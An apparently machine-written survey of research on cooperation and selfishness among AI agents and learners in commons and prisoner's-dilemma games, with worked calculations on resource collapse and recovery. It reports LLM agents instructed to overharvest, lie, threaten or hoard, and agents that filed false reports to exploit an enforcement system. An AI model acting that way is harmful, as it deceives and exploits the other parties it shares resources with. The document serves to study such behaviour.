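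Large groups can do worse than small ones even when their members have no conflict of interest. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), players had to reach a common target and received feedback only about the group as a whole. Larger groups did worse, and the decline was often steeper for language models than for people. Some people kept the same guess for an entire game, which left fewer players to coordinate, but no language model did this. Some of the welfare lost in large groups may therefore come from poor coordination rather than selfishness, especially in the collective-risk game, where agents have to work out which half of the group should contribute.

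A wider choice of actions can help with that problem. In Huynh and colleagues' game, an agent could contribute twice its fair share, and Grok 4.20 usually contributed close to the maximum. Adding one Grok agent to five Qwen agents was enough for the group to reach the target in most games, even though Qwen tended to give nothing in the last round. But every other model earned more than Grok when they were in the same group, and most contributed less as the number of Grok agents increased.

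## Whether a few selfish agents are enough to exhaust a shared resource

Harvesting a fishery or forest today can reduce what the group can harvest later, because the fish and trees that agents take can no longer reproduce. In a public goods game, by contrast, free-riding in one round reduces what the group can earn in the next only if other agents respond to it. A fishery or forest can collapse once the share of selfish agents reaches a threshold, even though selfish agents earn more than their neighbours at every share.

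### A threshold for the stock

The common-pool game that Willis and colleagues published is simple enough to show exactly whether a few selfish agents can exhaust a shared resource. The calculation below uses their rules but gives every agent a fixed role instead of a strategy written by a language model.

Let S be the current stock, K the most the resource can hold, and n the number of agents. In each round, a restrained agent takes S/(2n) and a heavy user takes twice as much, S/n. If a share x of the agents are restrained, the group takes (1 − x/2)S and leaves R = xS/2. What remains grows to R + 2R(1 − R/K), up to the capacity K, so the next round starts with a stock of

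(3x/2)S − [x²/(2K)]S².

When the stock is small, the second term hardly matters, and the stock changes by a factor of about 3x/2 per round. It can hold out only if this factor is larger than 1, so the resource survives only if x > 2/3. Above that share, the stock settles where one round's stock equals the next:

S* = (3/x − 2/x²)K.

The table shows the long-run results. The last two columns give each agent's harvest on a scale where 100 is what each would get if all agents were restrained.

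| Restrained share | Stock, % of capacity | Total harvest per round, % of capacity | A restrained agent gets | A heavy user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 50 | 100 | 200 (a lone newcomer) |
| 90% | 86 | 47.5 | 86 | 173 |
| 80% | 62.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 125 |
| 70% | 20 | 13 | 20 | 41 |
| 67% or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the share of selfish agents from zero to 10% reduces the group's harvest by only a twentieth, because the resource regrows fastest when agents leave it half full, and a slightly smaller remainder regrows almost as fast. Raising the share from 20% to 30% removes almost two thirds of the remaining harvest. Half the original harvest is gone when 26% of agents are selfish, and all of it is gone at 33%. The welfare threshold is therefore sharp, and an observer tracking total harvest would get little warning of it.

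However, there is no invasion threshold. In a large group, one agent's choice hardly affects the stock, so an agent that switches from restraint to heavy use doubles its harvest whatever the others do. If agents copy more successful peers, heavy use spreads from any starting share until the resource is gone. Once heavy users exceed about 24% of the group, they earn less than they would if everyone were restrained, but each still earns twice as much as a restrained agent.

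The missing invasion threshold can reappear in small groups. Suppose that groups of four play for 20 rounds, starting with a full stock, and that an agent earns 10 if everyone is restrained and about 11.5 if it is the only heavy user. If its group already contains one heavy user, it earns about 5.8 by staying restrained but only 3.1 by joining in, because a second heavy user destroys the stock. If groups form at random, restrained agents die out when they start below about 14% of the population and otherwise settle at about 84%. This fits the much better results for small groups in the simulations by Willis and colleagues.

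### One greedy agent in a fishery

In the calculation, one heavy user among five lowers the stock but does not exhaust it. Experiments with language models have often ended much worse.

Several studies use versions of GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, but the lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. A full lake can therefore supply 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. A run lasts 12 months. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, have the same mathematics.

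The researchers tested a greedy newcomer with GPT-4o, the best of their models. Four agents had three months to establish a norm before the newcomer joined. The researchers told the newcomer to make money, to break rules if necessary and not to care whether the lake would have fish in future. With the newcomer, 5 of 15 runs lasted the full 12 months, compared with 8 of 15 in the ordinary game. The average survival time fell from 9.3 months to 6.6.

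The only runs that survived were the five in the fishery. In one reported example, the newcomer began with a large catch and cut back after the others talked to it. The pasture lasted only 4.4 months on average, so it usually collapsed soon after the newcomer arrived. The arithmetic was identical in both scenarios, so the difference must come from how the agents understood or discussed them.

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, tested a wider range of bad behaviour. They put one uncooperative agent in a group of four. Another model planned that agent's moves and messages in advance and revised the plan after each round. The agent might take too much openly, lie about its intentions, threaten the others, punish them, grab resources early or hoard out of fear of shortage. The table averages over these six behaviours.

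| Model | All-cooperative runs that lasted 12 rounds | Runs with one uncooperative agent that lasted 12 rounds | Average rounds survived with that agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 0% | 3.5 |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 20% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 0% | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |

The paper's main result is that cooperative groups survived all 12 rounds without overuse, while any uncooperative behaviour could cause collapse within one to seven rounds. The result for cooperative groups holds only for the two OpenAI models. Groups of Mistral 7B agents exhausted the resource in the first round with or without a bad actor, so their failure is not evidence about selfish invasion.

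Open greed and early grabbing caused the fastest collapse, while groups with a liar lasted longer. Groups with a punisher lasted longest, because the punisher took a modest amount until somebody else exceeded its limit. In one plan, the limit was 8 units, and the punisher would respond to any violation by taking 40 units in every remaining round, which would hurt everybody.

Newer models manage the ordinary fishery better than most of the 2024 models did, though not perfectly. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models in a version of the fishery where each agent also needed seven units a month to stay in the game. No agent was told to be greedy, yet only 72.5% of runs lasted 12 rounds. A greedy agent therefore does not always cause the collapse that follows its arrival, and a fair test needs the same model's failure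 rate without that agent. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the original GovSim results and found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

### Why one agent can be enough

GovSim differs from the calculation most importantly in how much one agent may take. A GovSim agent may ask for all the fish in the lake, whereas a heavy user in the game by Willis and colleagues gets at most S/n, so its harvest shrinks along with the stock.

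In GovSim, even modest overfishing by some agents can collapse the fish stock if the others stick to a fixed catch. The next table applies the doubling rule to a full lake with five agents.

| One agent's monthly catch | If the other four keep taking 10 tons each | What each of the four could take and still keep the lake full |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | the lake stays full | 10 tons |
| 11 tons | it empties in month 6 | 9.75 tons |
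| 20 tons | it empties in month 3 | 7.5 tons |
| 30 tons | it empties in month 2 | 5 tons |
| 60 tons | it empties in month 1 | impossible |

One extra ton a month is enough to exhaust the lake, because five catches of 10 tons leave just enough fish to refill it to 100 tons. If four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 11, the remaining 49 tons double to only 98. The next month starts 2 tons short. If the catches stay the same, the month after that starts 6 tons short, and the shortfall continues to more than double each month.

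A low stock also regrows faster in the game by Willis and colleagues, where what remains nearly triples, than in GovSim, where it only doubles. If heavy users take twice the restrained share of whatever stock there is, a resource that multiplies by g when scarce survives only if x, the fraction of users who are restrained, is greater than 2/g. With g = 3, this gives the two-thirds threshold. With g = 2, everybody has to be restrained. The decline would still be slow, since one heavy user among five would reduce the lake by a fifth each month. Rapid collapse requires agents to take fixed amounts, or one agent to take far more than double the restrained share.

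Group size matters because it determines each agent's share of the group. In a group of five, one selfish agent is 20% of the group and two are 40%, which leaves 60% showing restraint, below the two-thirds limit. In a large group, one agent can do little harm if its catch is limited. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) used a fishery with 4 to 20 agents and an initial stock of 3,000 over 15 rounds. If a rule capped each agent's catch at 100 per round, a lone greedy agent could remove only 1,500 in total, so it could not empty the fishery even if no fish ever bred. Models that tie the catch to effort have a similar safeguard. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) sets an agent's catch at its effort times the stock times a fixed efficiency, so even full effort takes only a set fraction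 of the stock.

But even in a large group, one selfish agent can exhaust the resource if the others don't adjust their harvest to the remaining stock. Suppose 200 agents share a lake of 4,000 tons that doubles in the same way. If 199 of them take 10 tons each and one takes 50, the lake empties in the sixth month. If the 199 take 9 tons each and the other still takes 50, the lake stays full.

### How the others react

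That last example shows how the rest of the group can compensate for one greedy agent, but doing so rewards greed. In the five-agent lake, when one agent takes 20 tons and the other four cut back to 7.5 each, the lake survives and the greedy agent earns almost three times as much as each of the others. Protecting the collective return in this way makes selfish types more likely to spread.

Reactions can also speed up the collapse, as they would with the punisher that takes 40 units, or slow it down. Willis and colleagues noticed that their models' common-pool strategies depended mainly on the remaining stock and less on what other agents did. Claude's Selfish strategies began aggressively but seemed to become more restrained later, when the stock was probably running low. The calculation assumes fixed roles, so it leaves this out.

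*Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026) uses a fishing game to compare persuasion and enforcement, two ways of trying to change the greedy agent itself. One greedy outsider drove the stock to zero within two or three rounds, and social pressure generally failed to prevent it. When a majority vote could immediately return the offender's catch to the pool, the group's results improved 2.7- to 4.3-fold across four families of models, with eight runs per condition. Removing the outsider, or returning its catch later, worked less well.

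The GovSim rules suggest why timing matters. If four agents take 10 tons each and an outsider takes 50, only 10 tons remain. Returning the outsider's catch immediately would leave 60 tons, enough to refill the lake. If the group removes the outsider without returning the catch, the remaining 10 tons grow to 20, half of what the four usually catch in a month. They would have to stop fishing until the stock recovered.

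Unlike cutting back, which only protects the stock, restitution also takes away the greedy agent's gain, so it could stop greed from spreading too. Groups may also find restitution easier to agree on than removal. In Rehm's experiments, where agents could propose and vote on binding rules, only 1.6% of proposals to remove a named agent passed, compared with 35% of proposals to cap catches. Those agents faced possible scarcity, not a greedy outsider, so they may have had less reason to remove anyone.

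Two recent Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. But conversation can't restrain an agent that ignores it, and the group has to notice the problem first. In the March 2026 version of their study, Kulshreshtha and colleagues also used language models to look for uncooperative agents, but the models largely failed to detect some behaviours.

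Selfish agents can also misuse enforcement. Ye and Steinhardt studied groups in which half the agents were bad actors and any single report immediately removed the accused. In the fishery, agents instructed to win at all costs filed many false reports. Models that had become generally misaligned through training on bad advice or insecure code mostly reported real overfishing there, perhaps because overfishing by others hurt them as well. Ye and Steinhardt got better results by tracking how reliable each agent's reports were and increasing the penalty for repeated abuse. A majority vote is harder for one outsider to misuse, but a selfish majority could use it against restrained agents.

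### Greedy agents and selfish learners

A GovSim newcomer that does not care about future fish differs from a selfish learner. An agent that wanted the largest total catch over the year would have a reason to preserve the lake. If its four neighbours always took 10 tons a month, it would do best to take 10 tons a month for 11 months and the remaining 60 in the last month, for a total of 170. If it took 60 tons in the first month, the lake would be empty and its total would be 60. If all five agents took 10 tons every month, each would catch 120.

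The experiments with one greedy agent therefore show that a commons can be fragile, but not that greedy agents would spread. An agent that takes 20 tons a month earns more than its neighbours until the lake empties in month 3, but ends up with less than half of what members of restrained groups earn in a year. As in the five-agent river game, users would copy this agent if they compared results only within their own group, but not if they compared them across many groups.

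But when every agent is a selfish learner, none can count on its neighbours' restraint. In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) trained Q-learners on a version of the GovSim fishery. Groups of 5 and of 200 selfish learners both emptied the lake in the first month. Each agent caught 20 tons, when it could have caught 120 over a year if all had shown restraint. Like the naive learners in the stag hunt, each agent ignored how its behaviour would change what the others did.

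Prosocial learners were not reliably better. In groups of five, agents that learned from the group's average reward and explored at random 10% of the time kept fish in the lake for 12 months, with an average catch of 113 tons. At the same exploration rate, groups of 200 emptied the lake in the first month, even though they included no selfish agents. As in Clean Up, a shared reward may have made it hard for an agent to tell whether its restraint helped.

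Kant-Q, the method the paper proposes, avoids this problem by learning only from rounds in which every agent took the same action. Each agent learns which catch gives it the most when everyone chooses it. When the agents explored in step, they reached the full 120 tons each in both group sizes. But a Kant-Q agent does not detect or punish a neighbour that behaves differently, and Bharadwaj and colleagues tested no mixed groups. Kant-Q may therefore teach agents restraint but leave them open to invasion.

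### A dilemma without a stock

Selfish behaviour does less lasting damage when there is no shared resource to exhaust. In *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with 10 rounds per match. The payoffs were the same as in the Moran studies. Two cooperators got 3 each, two defectors got 1 each, and in a mixed pair the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0.

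One agent takes part in only four of the group's ten pairs. If it always defects and the others always cooperate, the group's total payoff falls by 7%. If the others retaliate by defecting only against it, the total falls by 27%, but the other six pairs lose nothing.

The researchers made 0%, 40% or 100% of the group "resilient cooperators", agents told to keep cooperating, forgive mistakes and retaliate only briefly. The rest had only the basic instruction to maximise their own score. Agents could not recognise partners from earlier matches, though they saw anonymous records of past play.

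Adding two resilient cooperators to a group affected the other three agents differently depending on the model:

| Model | Type of model | Change in the other agents' cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | +14 percentage points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | reasoning | +12 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | reasoning | +1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | instruction-tuned | −9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | instruction-tuned | −12 |

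These changes are gradual, unlike the collapse of a fishery, even though 60% of the agents were playing for their own score. The resilient cooperators cooperated 4 to 24 percentage points less in these mixed groups than in groups of only their own type. Jung and colleagues tested only three compositions, so they could have missed a threshold between them. They also did not compare the two types' earnings, so the results don't show which type would spread. The models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The split between the models suggests that a cooperative minority can encourage some payoff-seeking agents to cooperate while giving others easier targets to exploit.

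## Whether cooperation can return after it has collapsed

A population can stay selfish long after the conditions that made it selfish have gone, which makes a collapse of cooperation harder to reverse than to cause. This is an example of hysteresis, where a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions.

### Why the way back is longer

In the earlier stag-hunt example, two prosocial agents earn 4 each and two selfish agents earn 2 each, while in a mixed pair the selfish agent earns 3 and the prosocial agent earns 0. Selfish agents need just over a third of the population to take over, but prosocial agents need more than two thirds to return. If prosocial agents replace only half of an all-selfish population, they earn 2 on average while the remaining selfish agents earn 2.5, so the prosocial share falls back to zero.

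Restoring the old payoffs may not bring cooperation back either. Suppose the payoff for exploiting a prosocial partner, c, rises from 3 to 5. Selfish agents then invade from any starting share. If c later returns to 3, the population stays selfish, because recovery needs a prosocial share of 2/(6 − c), which is two thirds when c is 3. Even if c fell to 0, recovery would need a prosocial share of one third.

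Lowering c does little to restore cooperation because selfish agents have nobody to exploit when everyone is selfish. A few prosocial agents can spread only if b, their payoff from selfish partners, rises above the 2 that selfish agents earn from one another.

This difficulty arises only under bistability. Where the two types can coexist, a few prosocial newcomers are enough to start a recovery. Where selfish agents earn more in every mix of the two types, no recovery lasts unless prosocial agents replace every selfish agent.

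### When the resource is gone

A change in behaviour cannot revive a resource that has fallen to zero. In the common-pool game that Willis and colleagues used, the stock regrows from whatever the agents leave, so if they leave nothing, it stays empty.

Even if a little of the stock remains, it takes time to recover. Under the rules of that game, a stock at 1% of capacity needs 15 rounds to pass 90% if every agent harvests at the restrained rate. If nobody harvests, it is full after five rounds, but nobody earns anything in the meantime. Games in that study lasted only 20 rounds.

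Some resources collapse before they reach zero. Fish that have become too scarce may fail to find mates, for example, so their numbers keep falling even if fishing stops. Ecologists call a fall in growth at low numbers the Allee effect. Tu, Menegazzo and colleagues (2024), in *The role of the Allee effect in common-pool resource and its sustainability*, combined it with a population of cooperators, who harvest lightly, and defectors, who harvest heavily. If R is the stock as a fraction of capacity and x is the share of cooperators, the stock changes at the rate

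dR/dt = T·R[(R/A − 1)(1 − R) − xe_C − (1 − x)e_D].

Here T sets the speed of growth, and e_C and e_D are the harvest rates of cooperators and defectors. A is the stock below which the resource shrinks even without harvesting.

In the main example, A is 0.1, e_C is 0.5 and e_D is 1.5. Whether the stock recovers depends on both its starting level and the starting share of cooperators:

| Starting share of cooperators | The stock recovers if it starts above |
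|---|---|
| 100% | 16% of capacity |
| 50% | 24% |
| 0% | 32% |

With the stock at 25% of capacity, about 44% of the population has to cooperate for the resource to recover. This value is an approximation, because Tu and colleagues calculated only the two extremes exactly and drew a straight line between them. If the stock is below 16% of capacity, even full cooperation isn't enough, because cooperators still harvest more than the resource can replace.

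If the system starts on the right side of this line, the stock survives but cooperators still die out. This is because agents in this version of the model copy those who harvest more, and a defector always harvests three times as much as a cooperator. The stock settles at about 78% of capacity, with only defectors left.

The label "defector" is misleading in this example, since an all-defector population ends up harvesting more than twice as much in total as an all-cooperator one. This is partly due to the growth formula. When A is 0.1, the stock's maximum growth rate per unit is about twice what it would be in the standard model without an Allee effect. When A is 0.3, the maximum falls to about 0.41, which is too low to support even the cooperators' harvest rate of 0.5.

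In another version of the model, agents respond to the state of the resource instead of copying one another. Everyone moves towards cooperation when the stock is below A, and defection becomes more common as the stock rises above it. The stock then recovers from a wider range of starting points. In the main example, the equations give a stable state with the stock at 82% of capacity and about 20% of agents cooperating. But populations that start too low end with everyone cooperating and no resource left, and only restocking from outside can help them.

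### Slow learners as a reserve of reciprocity

If there is no resource to exhaust, selfish learners may be able to restore cooperation among themselves. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, by Wolfe and Plotkin, identifies unequal learning speeds among agents as one condition that makes this possible.

The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises its partner's by 1. Each agent has two probabilities. Its reciprocity, p, is the chance that it cooperates after its partner cooperates, and its forgiveness, q, is the chance that it cooperates after its partner defects. At every step, all agents play one another. Each then adjusts p and q in the direction that would raise its own average payoff fastest, by an amount that depends on its learning rate.

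Like the selfish partners of FMTL learners, an agent gains by cooperating more only if its partner's p − q exceeds the cost-to-benefit ratio, which is 0.5 here. When 2,500 agents with random starting strategies all had the same learning rate, they ended up always defecting. When their rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, they approached generous tit-for-tat, which almost always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Two agents playing this way earn nearly the highest possible joint payoff.

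Generous tit-for-tat is easy to disturb because p − q is exactly 0.5, so an agent earns the same whatever it does. If everyone becomes slightly more forgiving, p − q falls below 0.5, and every agent gains by cooperating less.

Agents with equal learning rates then lower both probabilities together. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that such a population never returns to generous tit-for-tat if all agents start from the same disturbed strategy and take small enough learning steps.

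With mixed rates, recovery works as follows:

1. Fast learners soon stop cooperating, while slow learners have barely changed and still have high reciprocity.
2. Once most partners defect, slow learners gain by becoming less forgiving. Their reciprocity hardly affects their payoff any more, because partners rarely cooperate, so it stays high.
3. The slow learners now play something close to tit-for-tat. Their p − q is well above 0.5, so other agents can gain by cooperating with them.
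4. If there are enough of these reciprocal agents, the others become more reciprocal too. Forgiveness then rises until the population is close to generous tit-for-tat again.

To test recovery from random disturbances, the researchers ran 500 simulations with equal learning rates and 500 with mixed rates. Each simulation started with 250 agents playing generous tit-for-tat. The researchers then shifted the strategies of a random fraction of the agents, from 1% to 100%, each by up to 0.01 in a random direction. Every agent returned to the highest level of reciprocity in all the mixed-rate populations, while none did in the equal-rate populations. The simulations go beyond the proof, which covers only populations whose agents all receive the same shift.

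These disturbances were tiny, so the experiment does not show recovery from an established state of defection. Another experiment suggests that mixed learning rates must be present before the collapse for cooperation to return. When the researchers let a population with equal rates lose its forgiveness and only then gave its agents mixed rates, the population ended in constant defection. Cooperation returned when they instead gave low, equal rates to a population that had lost its forgiveness under mixed rates.

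Slow learners can thus preserve reciprocity but not create it. If every agent always defects, p − q is zero for every agent, and none gains by cooperating, whatever its learning rate.

Random variation in learning can have a similar effect. A population with equal rates also approached generous tit-for-tat when the researchers added small random changes to each learning step. The random changes did not work for isolated pairs, about 99% of which fell below 5% cooperation. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) likewise reports that selfish learners often did better in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when they met partners from across a population than when they stayed in fixed pairs.

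All of Wolfe and Plotkin's agents remained selfish, so only their behaviour recovered. Their learning rates were also fixed for life. If they could copy the learning rates of more successful peers, slow learners might disappear, since an agent that keeps cooperating while others defect earns less than the defectors.

### One trusted agent among conditional defectors

A group can also be stuck in mutual defection because nobody has a good enough reputation. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* tested one agent trained with its COOPER method in a network with nine conditional defectors. These nine followed a fixed rule of defecting unless their partner's reputation was above 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

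Everyone started with a reputation of 0, so the conditional defectors would have defected on one another indefinitely. A conditional defector raised a partner's rating by 0.25 after each cooperation and lowered it by 0.25 after each defection. Agents also shared their ratings with their network neighbours. Without this gossip, a partner would have to cooperate three times before a conditional defector cooperated in return.

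The COOPER agent learned to accept this initial loss. Once its reputation was high enough, the others began cooperating with it, and it gave them better ratings in return. As those ratings spread, the conditional defectors also started to cooperate with one another. This happened fastest when the COOPER agent had many connections. The whole group earned more than with agents trained by the other methods in the comparison.

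The COOPER agent was not prosocial, since it learned only from its own payoff. In another test that included unconditional cooperators, it cooperated slightly less with them because it could exploit them. Its success among the conditional defectors depended on their fixed rule of cooperating with anyone of good standing. Agents that always defected would not have responded.

Recovery by this route also depends on honest gossip. In groups made up entirely of COOPER agents, the cooperation rate was about 73% when agents reported their ratings truthfully but 47% when they could misreport them. Starting ratings also mattered. The rate was 56% if everyone began with the worst possible reputation, as might happen after a collapse, and 38% if everyone began with the best, which the researchers suspect made it harder to tell cooperators and defectors apart.

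### When agents become selfish and prosocial again

Reputation can also change what agents try to achieve. In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. In a mixed pair, the defector earns 1 + b and the cooperator loses b, so b measures the temptation to defect.

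An agent's reputation, which lies between 0 and 1, rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects. If r is the average reputation of an agent's neighbours, the agent learns from the reward

F = (1 − r) × its own payoff + r × its neighbours' average payoff.

Agents are selfish when their neighbours have bad reputations and prosocial when their neighbours have good ones. When cooperation collapses, agents become more selfish, which makes recovery harder.

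The outcome depended on the temptation to defect:

| Temptation b | What happened |
|---|---|
| up to 0.42 | the population could reach full cooperation |
| close to the critical value | cooperation almost disappeared, then returned after about 100,000 steps |
| 0.47 | some runs reached about 80% cooperation, while others ended in full defection |
| higher | cooperation disappeared for good |

A short calculation explains why recovery needs clusters of cooperators. By cooperating instead of defecting, an agent lowers its own average payoff by b and raises its neighbours' average payoff by (1 + b)/4. Cooperating therefore increases the agent's reward if

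r > 4b/(1 + 5b).

At b = 0.47, r must be above 0.56. If cooperators have a reputation near 1 and defectors one near 0, at least three of an agent's four neighbours must cooperate. A cooperator on the straight edge of a large cluster has three cooperating neighbours, but one at a corner has only two. By this rule, small clusters shrink from their corners, while larger ones are more likely to last long enough to grow. When b is below one third, two cooperating neighbours are enough.

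Recovery can be far slower than collapse. In Zhao and colleagues' snapshots for b = 0.47, one run lost all its cooperators within 100,000 steps. In another, cooperative clusters took tens of millions of steps to spread across the grid. The agents chose at random 1% of the time, so some cooperation always reappeared for the clusters to grow from.

The researchers demonstrated hysteresis only in a simplified mathematical version of the model. As they raised the temptation b, cooperation collapsed at about 0.45, and it returned only after b had fallen below that value. In the simulations, two outcomes are possible at the same b, which is consistent with hysteresis, but the researchers did not report raising and then lowering b within a single run.

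Slow learning helped here too. Cooperation emerged only when agents gave little weight to new experiences and a lot to future rewards. Agents that learned faster settled on defection before reputations had time to build up.

Of the three learning studies, this model comes closest to modelling a return of prosocial types, because the agents' objectives change along with their behaviour. But all agents follow the same rule for how much weight to give their neighbours' payoffs. Purely selfish agents never replace them, so the model does not test whether prosocial agents could recover after being replaced.

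### When prosocial types have to return

If selfish agents have replaced the prosocial ones, recovery has to begin with a few prosocial newcomers. The FMTL learners that McAvoy and colleagues designed could take over starting from a share of one in a thousand, but only against partners that had enough time to learn. Chavalarias describes a route that does not require partners to learn new strategies, using the model with address books, in which a few altruists cannot invade an entirely selfish population.

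The route back to cooperation begins with reciprocators, who respond in kind to a partner's move. When they move first with a stranger, they cooperate only if they expect to do better than by defecting. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 0.75, mutual defection gives each 0.25, and a lone defector gets 1 while its partner gets nothing. Reciprocators then cooperate with strangers only if they make up more than a third of the population.

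Below that share, reciprocators in a population without altruists behave exactly like selfish agents. They defect first and answer defection with defection, even among themselves. Because they earn the same as selfish agents, their numbers can rise or fall by chance.

Reciprocators matter once altruists appear. When an altruist offers to cooperate, a reciprocator accepts. A reciprocator that has defected on an altruist and received cooperation also adds the altruist to its address book, and cooperates the next time it chooses that partner. Altruists therefore gain more and more partners who return to them, whereas no one returns to a selfish agent, because selfish agents always defect when they respond.

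With the payoffs above, if agents live for about 100 periods and choose 70% of their partners at random, the model's formulas imply that a few altruists can spread once reciprocators make up about 1.6% of the population. The true threshold is probably higher, because the formulas ignore cases in which an agent's only contact dies before the agent finds another. These cases matter most when altruists are rare.

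Chavalarias, in *Modeling Endogenous Social Networks* (2005), simulated this case with 1,000 agents, starting from 80% selfish agents, 19% reciprocators and 1% altruists. Altruists spread, and the population circled around a lasting mixture of all three types for 250 average lifetimes. The calculated centre of that mixture was 26% altruists, 23% reciprocators and the rest selfish agents. In a more stable setting, where agents chose only 30% of partners at random, populations that began with 10% altruists and 10% reciprocators lost all their selfish agents.

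These simulations show prosocial types regaining ground, but they leave out the slowest part of the recovery. The first assumes that reciprocators have already reached 19% of the population by chance. With no advantage, a single reciprocator in a population of 1,000 has about a 0.5% chance of multiplying to 190 and about a 6% chance of reaching 16, the 1.6% in the calculation above. Many such newcomers would probably die out before one spread widely enough, and altruists would then have to appear before the reciprocators' numbers fell again.

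The route also depends on how the model measures success. As in the experiment by Tennant and colleagues, extra games can never lower an agent's total payoff, which favours altruists because they are the most popular partners. If being exploited lowered their payoff, this popularity could be a disadvantage, and altruists would need more reciprocators around them before they could return.
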